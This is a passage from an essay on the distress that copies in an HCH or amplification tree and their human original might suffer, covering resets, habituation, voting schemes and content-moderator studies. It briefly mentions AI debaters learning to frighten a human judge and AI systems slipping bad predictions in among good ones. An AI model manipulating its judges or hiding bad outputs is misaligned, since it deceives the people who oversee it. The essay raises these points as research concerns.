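The assumption that nothing frightens the copy again is doubtful over a whole day. Its question remains on the screen, and a sub-answer may contain worse news. It also has time to ruminate, or go over the same distressing thought repeatedly without resolving it. A copy isn't reset during its session, so the earlier equation for distress in an unreset mind can also describe a single day. If each hour adds 1 unit of distress and 0.8 of the total carries over to the next hour (both invented numbers), distress is 1 after an hour and about 4.5 after ten. Ten copies working an hour each would all finish at 1. This is a good argument for short sessions, which limit distress by interrupting rumination early.

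The operator might find it hard to help a copy that panics. Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulated people, estimated in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show that a typical one would run about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, a copy's 24-hour day would last less than a minute and a half for the operator, and a 15-minute session would last less than a second. A human supervisor could not notice a copy's distress and step in in time. Software would have to detect the distress and stop the session, or the copy would have to be able to stop it.

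### A copy that knows what it is

A copy may find its own situation more disturbing than the question it has been given. It may realise that it is a copy, that its existence will end when it replies, and that people will rely on its answer in a matter of life and death. None of the experiments put anyone in a comparable position, since participants wrote about dying at some unknown time and then went home.

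Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated people, whom he calls "ems". Most are "spurs", temporary copies who do a short task and are then gone. Ems earn close to subsistence wages and work most of the time, and employers usually copy whole teams together.

A spur has some reasons to accept its end. The em it was copied from usually carries on with the same personality, plans and friends, and lacks only the memory of the spur's task. If the spur identifies with everything the two share, it loses only a few hours. Shulman makes a similar comparison, to forgetting a night of heavy drinking. Employers would also prefer to copy ems who hold this view, because a spur that spent its session grieving over its end would get little done. The spur also knows that its end is coming. In a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, Hanson includes "sudden unexpected death" among the things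 that even poor ems need not suffer, along with hunger, exhaustion and pain.

Hanson also thinks that outsiders judge such lives too quickly. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of emulated workers, he asks critics to look at the em era first from the point of view of its typical residents, including what they enjoy and take pride in. For example, a spur that exists for one afternoon might be proud of solving a problem.

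The Econlib review argues that Hanson greatly overstates how good an em's life would be, and rejects the idea that a fate is less bad because it is normal. The reviewer writes that parents who learn their child will earn a subsistence wage feel no better on hearing that nearly every human and animal in history has lived that way. A copy might likewise feel no better on hearing that a million others in the tree have already been deleted.

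Deletion also differs from forgetting an evening of drinking because the drinker wakes up the next day, while the copy whose session is ending cannot expect to wake up as somebody who once had that session. A person may sincerely believe, before being copied, that deletion would be no worse than forgetting, and then find at the end of the day that they no longer believe it. Experience would not necessarily correct this belief in advance. An em that has made a thousand spurs remembers only being the one who carried on, so the arrangement may seem safer than it is for the next spur.

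A copy in a tree may also have less to comfort it than a spur has. The em a spur was copied from is usually still running and may use the result that afternoon. For a copy in a tree, only a saved file may remain, and the original human could have died long ago. Most of Hanson's ems are also at least 50 years old in subjective time and grew up among people who make spurs. The original human, at least the first time, will have no such experience.

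### Copies who decline to work

Some people might refuse. In an online exchange, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of HCH, discussed what a tree of copies of himself would do. He expected most of them to look at the set-up and politely mutiny. They might agree to test it, but they wouldn't expect it to work, and he imagined them returning an answer like "lol nope".

Wentworth thinks HCH is a terrible way to organise copies because it resembles an enormous bureaucracy, and he doubts that a society of people like him would have bureaucracies at all. These reasons have nothing to do with dread. He is more hopeful about a simulated society where his copies could form small teams, talk on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. But he is suspicious of this optimism, since most people probably think an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and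 most are probably wrong.

Refusal is poor evidence of distress, because an operator who gets nothing back from a copy may not be able to tell whether it was frightened or thought the job was pointless. The subject of death alone doesn't seem to make many people quit. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 30 of the 127 people assigned to write about death dropped out (24%), as did 31 of the 136 assigned to write about groceries (23%). But those volunteers could leave at any time and carry on with their lives. A copy that leaves brings its own end forward, so it might stay even when it is miserable.

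### Whether to tell copies the truth

If knowing its situation upsets a copy, the operator could try to keep that knowledge from it. A copy that believed it was an ordinary employee answering a question before lunch would not worry about deletion, and it might think more clearly if it also didn't know how important its answer was. Some of this happens without deception, because many copies see only a small technical question.

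Hiding from a copy that it is a copy would be difficult. The original human presumably agreed to be copied and remembers agreeing, so a copy will suspect what it is as soon as it is alone with a question and a text box. To prevent this, the operator would have to either remove the memory of that conversation or save the start state before asking for consent, which means copying someone who has not agreed. The copy also needs to know how the tree works, because it can choose more sensible sub-questions if it knows who will answer them.

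A copy that discovers the truth halfway through a session may be worse off than one that knew all along. It learns at the same time that it will soon end and that the people in charge have lied to it, and it has only the rest of the session to deal with both. It may also stop trusting the question and the sub-answers, or answer dishonestly in return. If the clue that reveals the truth is in the question, many copies will find it.

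Telling the original human the truth before copying seems better than deceiving the copies or telling them at the start of each session. The original could learn how the tree works, spend some weeks thinking about it, talk to other people and decide whether to go ahead. The operator would then save the start state, so each copy would remember those weeks. It might still feel afraid, but it would not spend the first five minutes of a 15-minute session finding out what it was. It would also remember agreeing, though that is not quite the same as consenting now.

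When the "copy" is a model trained on a person's recorded answers, those answers come from someone who knows they will survive the session. A model that imitates them accurately might never mention its own end. Its calm text would reflect the recorded person's situation and would be weak evidence about whether the model felt anything.

### Choosing the start state

The operator has to choose an original human and a moment in that person's life, and a good choice could probably prevent a lot of distress. People with higher self-esteem may be better candidates. They reported less fear in all three experiments in which Treger and colleagues measured it, whichever topic they had written about. A person one standard deviation higher in self-esteem scored about a third to a half of a standard deviation lower in fear (standardised coefficients between −0.35 and −0.52), and self-esteem predicted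 fear better than the topic did. Morger found the same relationship with anxiety.

This doesn't prove that self-esteem protects anyone, because the researchers measured it without changing it, and secure people may differ from others in many ways. But an operator wouldn't need to know the cause if some people reliably stay calm when facing terrible questions and tests like Shulman's can identify them. The operator could also pick the moment when the person was calmest, as Shulman would pick the most productive one.

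A very calm start state can also make a copy less useful. Some people are calm about extinction because they have thought about it for years and come to terms with it, and others because they can't really imagine it. If the operator selects only for low distress, it may get someone of the second kind, who will put less effort into finding ways to prevent a catastrophe. It would make sense to test both distress and the quality of the answers, and to accept a somewhat worried copy if its answers are better.

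### When all the copies fail together

Copies that share a start state also share its weaknesses, which makes it hard for them to correct each other. Say that a copy fails when distress leads it to give an answer that it would reject if it were calm. A natural precaution is to give the same question to five copies and take the majority answer. Suppose that each copy fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least three of the five fail is

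10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86 per cent. The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five failures. But if the copies always fail on the same questions, then whenever one fails they all do, and the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The four extra copies have achieved nothing.

Copies that start from the same state and read the same words are likely to be closer to the second case. If the emulation is fully deterministic and the inputs are identical, all five copies will write identical answers. Slight differences in wording or a little random noise would make their answers diverge, but the copies would still share their fears. Suppose that half of the failures come from questions that upset every copy and the rest are independent. All five copies then fail on 5 per cent of questions, and each copy fails on about 5.3 per cent of the others.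 The majority is wrong in about 5.1 per cent of cases, nearly always because of the shared fear.

Christiano studied a related problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. Combining the work of many copies creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. If an answer depends on ten helpers who each fail 1 per cent of the time, at least one will fail almost 10 per cent of the time. He suggested letting three agents talk and then having each propose an action. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent has a small probability ε of going bad, the chance that two or more do is roughly 3ε², or about 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. Christiano hoped that when only one agent is bad, the two good ones would recognise each other's proposals as sound more often than chance.

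The scheme assumes that agents fail more or less at random. A reader pointed out that voting makes things worse on any question where an agent is likely to fail. If a horrifying question makes each of five voters fail 90 per cent of the time, the majority fails 99 per cent of the time, even when the copies fail independently. Christiano treated failures that depend on the input as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. He supposed that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In the tree of about 1.1 billion one-day sessions described earlier, that would happen to some 1,100 copies. Their neighbours could outvote them if they were scattered at random, but if a particular question caused the urge, every copy that received the question would have it and none would be left to outvote them.

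Existential distress is probably more like the second kind of failure, because it comes from thinking about particular things. A question about the death of a child may overwhelm every copy of someone who has lost one, on the first run and on the thousandth. An operator who tries that question on a few copies before building the tree will probably see all of them react badly, whereas the same test would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million accident. But a test covers only the questions somebody thought to include, and people want to build such trees partly to answer questions that nobody has been able to think through.

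The operator could instead use several start states. Saving the same person on five different days would help with bad moods, but not with a fear the person has had since childhood. Five different people would be less likely to all break down over the same question, and a voter who remained calm could notice that another had not. But Christiano intended the tree to give one human's enlightened judgement. With five people it would no longer do so, and the operator would have to decide whose judgement to follow when five calm people disagreed.

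## What else a reset erases: habituation, coping and complaint

Many people who repeatedly face terrible questions get used to them, rather than feeling worse over time as advocates of resets assume. Someone who has estimated the death toll of an engineered virus nine times may find the tenth estimate tedious. A copy that is reset after each estimate can't get used to the task, because it always experiences the estimate as its first.

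### Why repetition can weaken or strengthen a reaction

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, which excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. Sensitization is the strengthening of a response with repetition. In the 1970s Groves and Thompson proposed that the two processes compete. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* describes their theory, in which repetition weakens the direct pathway from stimulus to response but can also raise an animal's general arousal, which strengthens the response. According to *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, sensitization tends to dominate at first and habituation later, so a reaction may rise before it falls.

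Whether a stimulus produces habituation or sensitization depends partly on its strength. In some laboratory experiments, a gentle touch produces habituation and a forceful one produces sensitization. *Learning in Plants* lists other general rules. Habituation is faster when the stimulus comes often, and it extends to similar stimuli. It wears off after a long break, and a strong new stimulus can bring the old response back.

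If these rules hold for dread, a person who faces mild, similar questions every day should get used to them, while one who faces a vivid new horror every few months may not. But the rules describe responses as simple as a sea slug withdrawing its gill, so evidence from frightened people is more relevant here.

### What patients keep between sessions

In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly confronts something they fear while nothing bad happens. Distress can fall during a session and from one session to the next. A reset copy could still feel relief during a session, but it would lose the improvement between sessions.

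In *Within- and Between-Session Prefrontal Cortex Response to Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy*, Landowska, Roberts and colleagues (2018) had 13 people afraid of heights walk along a virtual plank above a six-metre drop. Over three sessions their average distress fell from 53 to 20, and each session began at about the level where the last had ended. Reset copies would have begun every session at 53.

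In *Subjective and objective stress during body exposure*, 35 adolescents with anorexia or severe body dissatisfaction went through four exposure sessions in two and a half weeks. Their average stress rating fell from 6.43 in the first session to 4.84 in the last. The researchers found no significant change within sessions, so a reset after each one would have erased all the measurable improvement.

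Short sessions do not seem to prevent habituation. *Public speaking anxiety decreases within repeated virtual reality training sessions* reports a study by Van Minnen and Foa in which patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relived their trauma in imagination, 32 of them for 30 minutes at a time and 60 for an hour. Distress changed differently within sessions in the two groups, but it fell equally well between sessions.

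Howell, Myers and Mellman (2018) ran the experiment most like a copy's work, reported in *Subjective, physiological activation and habituation, and response to written trauma narrative exposure*. They asked 29 people with PTSD to write about their trauma in four half-hour sessions. The participants reported less distress over the sessions, but their physiological arousal did not fall in the same way.

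A meta-analysis by Vossbeck-Elsebusch (2017), *Emotional Processing Theory Put to Test*, found that patients whose distress fell more, within sessions or between them, tended to benefit more from treatment. The evidence is thin. The within-session result comes from 116 people and the between-session result from 304, and selective reporting affected the between-session result. Most of these patients had a therapist with them, and people who begin treatment at a bad moment often improve somewhat anyway.

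New material can undo some of the benefit. Patients in *Treating patients with driving phobia by virtual reality exposure therapy* had a lower peak of fear in their second session than in their first, but the peak returned to its original level in the third, when they drove harder virtual routes.

### Getting used to death and disaster

Unlike a person on a virtual plank, who discovers that they don't fall, a person thinking about death doesn't discover that what they fear won't happen. *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* points out that someone who fears death because they will one day cease to exist is not mistaken about the facts, but treatment can still help them. The same article reports a review by Menzies and colleagues of 15 randomised trials, in which psychological treatments reduced death anxiety by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Cognitive behaviour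 therapy, which works on patients' thoughts and habits, reduced it by 1.7, while other therapies had little effect. According to *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, the most effective versions centred on graded exposure, in which patients face what they fear in small steps.

So people can become less afraid of something they are right to expect. This is the best evidence that habituation could help with the questions in a tree, but it concerns death. None of these studies had people ask day after day whether life has meaning or whether the world is real. Such questions may also change as a person thinks about them. Someone might have a more distressing idea on the second day than on the first, much as the driving patients faced harder routes in their third session.

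Studies of nurses who care for dying people give mixed evidence on whether repeated exposure to death reduces distress. *Exploring the variations in death anxiety among oncology nurses in China* found less death anxiety among those who had worked longer. Experience may have helped them, or the most anxious nurses may have left. *Analysis of Nurses' Attitudes toward Patient Death* concludes that medical staff often cannot cope with patients' deaths, even when they encounter them frequently. In a survey of 114 nurses cited in *Readiness of nurses when faced with a patient's death*, 36 per cent said they felt no anxiety with dying patients, but 38.6 per cent often felt sad and 32.5 per cent helpless.

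Evidence for sensitization comes from disasters. In *Association Between Repeated Exposure to Hurricanes and Mental Health*, Garfin, Thompson and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,637 Florida residents as Hurricane Irma approached in 2017, again a month after it, and once more after Hurricane Michael in 2018, when 1,113 replied. Each extra point of post-traumatic stress after Irma, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.42 more points after Michael. Losing property or being hurt in Irma was linked to stress after Michael only indirectly, through the stress people had reported after Irma.

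Garfin and colleagues interpret this as sensitization. But some people may react strongly to every storm, which would produce much the same pattern. The researchers controlled for earlier diagnoses of anxiety and depression, but diagnoses would miss many people who worry a lot and have never seen a doctor about it.

A copy would usually read about a catastrophe on a screen, so research on news coverage is also relevant. *It matters what you see* reports that after the Boston Marathon bombings, people who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day had more acute stress than those who followed it less. Following this much coverage predicted stress better than having been at the scene, but distressed people may watch more news. In Israel, however, greater exposure to armed conflict was associated with fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, according to *Variability in the psychological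 impact of four waves of COVID-19*.

### Sixteen units or eighty

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the direction of change. Suppose that a person's first encounter with a question about extinction causes 8 units of distress, and that each later encounter causes half as much as the one before. Ten encounters add up to

8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 16

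Ten copies that each start afresh have 8 units each, or 80 in total. No single copy exceeds 8, and the person who was never reset doesn't either.

Resetting leads to less total distress when reactions grow with repetition. If each reaction is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the person's tenth reaction is almost 19 units and their total is about 127, while the ten copies still total 80.

| Each reaction, compared with the last | Tenth reaction | One person, ten exposures | Ten reset copies |
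|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.02 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 per cent weaker | 3.1 | 52 | 80 |
| The same | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 per cent stronger | 18.9 | 127 | 80 |

In the earlier carry-over equation, each session added the same amount of new distress, but here that amount changes with experience. Someone might become less easily upset while still carrying some of yesterday's fear.

If sensitization comes first and habituation later, whether resets reduce distress depends on how long the work lasts. Suppose a person's first three reactions are 8, 10 and 12 units of distress, and each later reaction is half the one before. After three exposures the person has had 30 units, while three reset copies would have had 8 each, or 24 in total. By the fifth exposure the person's total is 39 and the copies' is 40, and the difference keeps growing after that. An operator who tried out the tree for only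 three sessions would conclude that resets reduce distress, when over ten sessions they would nearly double it.

In dentistry, forgetting may be kind. The sedative midazolam stops patients from forming memories of their treatment, and *Outpatient intravenous sedation for dental treatment* suggests that this can interrupt a cycle of fear and avoidance. Forgetting the treatment also need not stop people from losing their fear. In the trial described in *Changes in symptoms of anxiety, depression, and PTSD*, 48 patients with dental anxiety had cognitive behaviour therapy and 48 had midazolam combined with a method for communicating with patients. A year later, dental anxiety had fallen by 1.7 standard deviations in both groups among those who completed the study. However, sedated patients still know that they went to the dentist and came home safely, while a copy restored to its start state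 has no memory of the event at all.

### A way of coping that no other copy inherits

People who work on grim questions for months may find ways to bear them. They might do the worst reading in the morning, or learn to think of a million deaths as a figure in an insurance table. Psychologists call the second method reappraisal, and it works quickly in the laboratory. Denny (2015) found that people felt less bad about unpleasant images when they reappraised them than when they simply looked, and that their bad feelings also lessened over three showings. A copy that finds a useful technique can use it until its session ends, but the next copy has to find it again.

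A complete reset also removes any skill the copy learned during its session. People with profound amnesia lose less, because their memory for skills can survive, as *Like a rolling stone* explains.

Some coping may also take longer than a session to learn, as cousin_it said of calculus. Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano answered that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and suggested testing the disagreement by experiment. Coming to terms with death may be more like learning calculus than picking up a useful tip. The adolescents who faced their own bodies needed several sessions to improve, and they remembered each one.

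### No copy can say that it is getting worse

Relatives of people with dementia sometimes have to break the same bad news more than once. Burton, Soiza and Quinn (2024), in *Guideline summary*, note that people who do not retain the news of a death may experience the grief again. Kato, Nakazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia*, surveyed 508 care managers in Japan, who often advise families on whether to tell a person with dementia that their spouse has died. Of those with experience of disclosure, 18 per cent had seen a patient's behavioural and psychological symptoms get worse as a result. The survey did not compare patients who heard the news once with those who heard it repeatedly, so it does not show how much the repetition hurts.

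A reset copy can tell someone that a question is upsetting, but not that it has been upsetting for months, because it doesn't remember being asked before. It is in a similar position to a patient who forgets bad news each time the family breaks it. The patient can't ask them to stop, since as far as the patient knows it has happened only once. Only the family remembers the other times and can decide to stop.

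Ordinary workers can protect themselves because they remember how often they have been distressed. Someone who feels dread one afternoon may blame a bad question and carry on, but someone who has felt it every working day for months has grounds to ask for other work, see a doctor or resign. If a thousand copies each have one bad afternoon before being reset, each may reasonably decide that it isn't worth mentioning.

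Yudkowsky also worried about whether the tree would keep the values of the people in it. Christiano had described to him a system of people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with "nobody having any concept of the global picture". Yudkowsky argued that good people cannot keep such a system good if none of them understands what it is doing. By the same reasoning, they cannot protect one another from distress if none of them can see its extent. A copy with ten helpers might notice that several of them sound frightened in their answers, but its own session will soon end too.

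### Preparing the start state

Nobody has tried to remedy these losses in a real tree, so the drawbacks of doing so are inferences from the design. One option is to let the person get used to the subject before the operator saves the start state. In the halving example, three exposures produce 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 units of distress and bring the next reaction down to 1. Ten copies made at that point would have 10 units between them, for a total of 24 instead of 80. With a thousand copies, the total would be 1,014 instead of 8,000. The reset even has an advantage here, because habituation normally wears off after a long break, but the saved state would preserve it indefinitely.

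The original human would probably bear the 14 units, along with any after-effects, and long exposure to disturbing work can harm people. If the preparation sensitized them instead, each exposure might cause 10 per cent more distress than the last. Three exposures would then raise the distress from the next one from 8 units to about 10.6, and a thousand copies would together have a third more distress than if nobody had prepared. An operator would therefore need to test a few copies from before and after the preparation and be willing to discard the later state.

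It is also uncertain how well anyone can prepare for existential fears. In *Relationship between End-of-Life Care Stress, Death Anxiety, and Self-Efficacy of Clinical Nurses*, Korean nurses who had studied end-of-life care had less death anxiety than those who hadn't, though nurses who were already less anxious may have been more willing to study it. *Reduction of death anxiety in patients with advanced cancer in short-term psychotherapy* concludes that people do not appear able to prepare for existential fears, although specialised therapy helps once they arise. That study had no control group, but its patients were close to death, and in that respect a copy near the end of its session is more like them than like the nurses.

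### Putting advice in the workspace

A copy that finds a way to stay calm could write it down for later copies. The advice should suit them unusually well, since its author had the same mind and the same fears. The operator could also test the advice cleanly by giving two groups of copies the same question and showing the note to only one group.

Reading a note for three minutes takes up a fifth of a 15-minute session, though it hardly matters in a day. A copy that reads how to bear the next question also learns that the question is hard to bear, and may start to dread it before reading it. The advice can also affect the answer. "Treat the deaths as figures in a table" might steady a copy that is estimating a probability, but it would be poor guidance for one deciding how much those deaths matter. A note may also be unable to convey some of what a person gains from repeated exposure. Reading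 about the plank, for example, is unlikely to reduce a fear of heights as much as walking along it.

### Keeping a log outside the copies

The operator could ask every copy to rate its distress, then store the ratings where no copy sees them. This would let the operator compare distress across sessions, which the copies can't do because each reset erases their memories of earlier ones. If a certain type of question regularly produced high ratings, the operator could shorten those sessions, reword the questions or stop asking them.

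The operator would have to look at the level of the distress scores as well as the trend. If each copy rates its distress at 7 out of 10, the log shows a flat line, and an alarm for worsening distress would never go off. Random checks could also miss rare problems. If a question went to only one copy in a million, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a copy that received it.

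The distress ratings may be unreliable. One copy might hide how upset it is so that its answer is taken seriously, and another might dwell on its distress because it has to rate it. In the trauma-writing study by Howell and colleagues, reported distress fell without a matching fall in bodily arousal, so an operator should record both. With an emulation, that means monitoring a simulated body for the whole session, which takes some computing power and reduces the copy's privacy. Someone must also have the authority to withdraw a question when the scores are bad, even if the operator very much wants it answered.

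## The original human, who is not reset

An operator can restore a copy to its start state as often as necessary, but not the living person whose answers a model learns from. If that person spends an afternoon estimating how likely humanity is to die out, they will remember it the next morning when a new question arrives. In a tree of emulated people, the original human might have to come in only once, on the day the operator saves the start state, but training a model to imitate the person requires their answers for months or years.

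### Why training needs a living person

Christiano and colleagues explain that a human has to take part in iterated amplification because nothing outside the process defines a good answer. A program can check who won a game of Go, but it can't check whether an answer about an acceptable risk of extinction is good. The only guide to a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the sub-answers, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. H′, the model that stands in for the person, can learn only from decisions the person has made.

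The person has to keep making those decisions throughout training, not just in the first month, because the assistant X keeps changing and people respond differently to a capable assistant than to one that writes nonsense. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep updating H′, which requires fresh examples from the person.

Other proposals ask people to judge answers instead of writing them. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article calling for experiments on how well people do this, suggests that they may judge worse when the arguments trigger strong emotions, though it says the opposite could be true. Judging could be harder on a person than answering, because the debaters train to win and will learn to frighten the judge if that helps them win.

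### Five hundred grave questions

Suppose that H′ needs 10,000 answers, which is within the range of the toy experiments. At 15 minutes each, a person working eight hours a day gives 32 answers a day and finishes in about 313 working days, or roughly 15 months. If 5 per cent of the questions (an invented share) concern grave matters such as death or catastrophe, the person spends 125 hours on 500 such questions. If the questions arrive in random order, about four days in five include at least one grave question (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81).

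The real number of answers could be much larger. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples than their toy tasks, although a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing might need fewer.

Longer sessions make the problem worse. If each example takes a whole day, 10,000 of them take 40 years at 250 working days a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky says Christiano's copies work for only a day because of this kind of constraint, since nobody could collect enough examples if each person had to work for a month. Yudkowsky also worried that an operator might need a million or more one-day samples to catch AI systems that slip bad predictions in among good ones. A million would take one person 4,000 years. Christiano guessed that a small number of samples for each bad system would be enough, and said that even needing a million people wouldn't necessarily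 rule out the project.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also estimates that aligning a very capable AI system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. HCH is based on one person's judgement, but a project of this size would have to record many people's.

### People who review disturbing material for a living

The closest evidence on how such people might fare comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies that measured or tried to improve reviewers' well-being, and little agreement on what to measure.

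*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, by Spence and colleagues, reports one of the first large surveys of moderators. The 188 respondents, recruited through professional networks and social media, completed a ten-item questionnaire about anxiety, depression and other problems over the past week. More than a third had moderate to severe distress (34.6 per cent). Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored worse than those who saw it less than once a month.

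Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. The high response rate makes it less likely that only the unhappiest workers replied. Of the participants, 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe distress. On the same questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, people with daily exposure scored about 4.5 points higher than those exposed weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those exposed less often. Nearly all of the increase therefore came between weekly and daily exposure.

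Someone who answers 32 random questions a day would be close to the daily group. But the survey asked moderators how often they saw content they found distressing, and people who are already anxious may find more of it distressing. Existing distress could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of exposure.

Neither survey can show whether distress builds up over months, because each questioned people only once. In the earlier survey, people who had been moderators for longer were not more distressed, but Spence and colleagues point out that those who suffer most may have quit.

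*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators engaged in resilience training program* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 311 moderators during their first three months in the job and again after five to ten months, and 131 of them a third time after 11 to 16 months. The original human would need about that long to give 10,000 short answers. Among those 131, the average score for secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms that come from other people's suffering) went from 20.2 to 20.4 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, which was not a statistically significant change. Burnout rose by about 1.2 points and resilience fell by 0.9, both small changes.

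These results are encouraging for a plan to ask one person grave questions for a year. However, the researchers work for the company that employs the moderators, and it screened them for resilience before hiring them and gave them resilience training. The study had no comparison group and couldn't establish why 180 people were missing from the last survey. Some may have quit because of distress, and others may have joined too recently or not replied. So there is fairly consistent evidence that moderators with daily exposure are more distressed, but not that their distress keeps rising month after month.

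For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and studied 45 technology workers in the United States. About 26 per cent of the moderators in each sample scored high enough for probable PTSD, and between 42 and 49 per cent for probable depression. The American sample included a comparison group of data labellers and technical support staff, who didn't expect to see much graphic material. Clinical interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than this group's, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

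Data labellers do work much like the original human's, since they also produce examples for a model to learn from. They were in the healthier group in this comparison, which suggests that the disturbing material and the conditions of moderation are more of a problem than repetitive labelling. But with only 45 people, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Gauthier and colleagues concluded that the amount of exposure alone doesn't determine the risk. Moderators with more negative automatic thoughts (such as "My future is bleak"), more stress in their lives and a habit of avoiding problems had worse symptoms, including three months later. Answering a question about extinction requires thinking about bleak futures, so it may be particularly hard for someone who already tends to think this way.

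### Imagining the harm oneself

Moderators look at things other people have made, but a person who has to answer "How could an AI system cause a catastrophe?" must invent the catastrophe. That is more like the work of AI red-teamers, who test a model by posing as malicious users and trying to get harmful material out of it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that taking an active part creates risks that watching doesn't, such as guilt and a changed view of oneself. They collected no new data, but drew on earlier research and on the experience of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators.

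In one experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she wasn't real, but they still showed physical signs of stress. The response was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. A catastrophe may therefore be easier to think about when it is hypothetical and written down, but thinking about it could still be harmful.

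Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews in which red-teamers reported poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. Red-teamers at the AI company Anthropic, by contrast, felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on the work's psychological effects, so nobody can say which experience is more typical. Pendse and colleagues also misreport the first moderator survey. They say it found moderate to severe distress in 93.1 per cent of moderators, but that figure is the share who scored outside the healthy range.

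### Violent images are not philosophical questions

A video of a murder and a question about whether life has meaning may distress people in different ways. Moderators often have unwanted mental pictures of what they have seen. A philosophical question leaves no such picture, but the person may keep arguing with themselves about it at night. Gauthier and colleagues suggest changing moderators' software so that graphic content is less likely to cause intrusive memories. Such changes probably wouldn't help someone who can't stop thinking about an argument.

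The standard definition of PTSD also fits moderation better, because it includes repeated exposure at work to the details of traumatic events, such as child abuse. An imagined pandemic in 2090 has not happened to anyone, so a person might be very distressed by thinking about it and still not meet the definition. Researchers studying original humans would therefore have to ask them directly about dread and hopelessness.

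The original human also works at a different pace. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift, and can try not to think about what they see. The original human gets 15 minutes and has to think hard about the question. That could make one question much worse than one image, but someone who faces one or two grave questions a day also has far fewer things to forget.

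### How the person's mood enters the copies

Every copy of an emulation starts in the mood of the saved state. What happens to the original human afterwards doesn't affect the copies unless the operator saves a new state to give them more recent knowledge. If the person has had a bad year in the meantime, the new copies will also start with its effects.

A model that learns from recorded answers has no single start state of this kind. It learns from everything the person wrote over 15 months, during which their mood may have changed many times. Suppose the person wrote 6,000 of the answers while calm and the other 4,000 while gloomy. A model that reproduces the full range of their answers will sound gloomy about 40 per cent of the time if the question hints at neither mood. If it always gives the most likely answer, it may sound calm every time.

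The mood may also persist within a session. H′ predicts each step from the transcript so far, so a gloomy first sub-question makes a gloomy final answer more likely. Two copies that both began with an empty workspace might therefore write differently, one like the person in their second week and the other like the person in their fourteenth month.

Training in rounds could give more weight to the person's later moods. X is no help at first, so the early examples mostly show how to manage without it. The examples of working with a capable X come only later, after the person has faced most of the grave questions. If there are ten rounds of 1,000 answers, the person has faced about 450 of the 500 grave questions before the tenth round begins. An operator who trained the final H′ mainly on that round would be training it to imitate someone who had already faced those 450 questions. The copies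 would start with an empty context and remember none of the questions, but they might still write as if they did.

The later person may be better at the work, because they have had a year's practice at splitting questions and habituation might have made them calmer. But moderators also describe becoming cynical and detached, and someone who has stopped feeling anything about large numbers of deaths might give those deaths too little weight in their answers.

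### Harm to the person and harm to the copies

The original human could suffer a great deal without any effect on the copies. A conscientious person might sleep badly for a year and still write careful, measured answers. A model trained on those answers would learn to write the same way, and an operator who checked only the text wouldn't know the person was sleeping badly.

The original human can also be fine while the problem appears in the model or the copies. The detached person feels fine, but the model learns their detachment. After a scan for an emulation, the original can go home and live a pleasant life while the copies face terrible questions. The original human can certainly suffer, but it is uncertain whether a copy can.

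An operator therefore has to check on the person and their answers separately. A clinician could ask the person about sleep, mood and drinking. To test whether the answers are changing, the operator could write 40 questions of similar difficulty and mix 20 into the first month's work and 20 into the last month's. If the later estimates of danger are much higher, the person has changed, but the operator would still have to work out whether they had become more frightened or better informed.

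### Limits, breaks and varied work

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting daily exposure. A limit of one grave question a day would give the person more time to recover between questions, but they would still face all 500, and the job would take 500 working days instead of 313.

The operator could instead group all the grave questions on certain days. At 32 a day they would fill about 16 days, or roughly one day every four weeks. Moderators with monthly or weekly exposure were less distressed than those with daily exposure, which may favor this schedule, but the surveys measured how often people saw disturbing material, not how much they saw at a time. Eight hours of questions about extinction could be far worse than one or two a day. It would be sensible to try both schedules with a few volunteers first.

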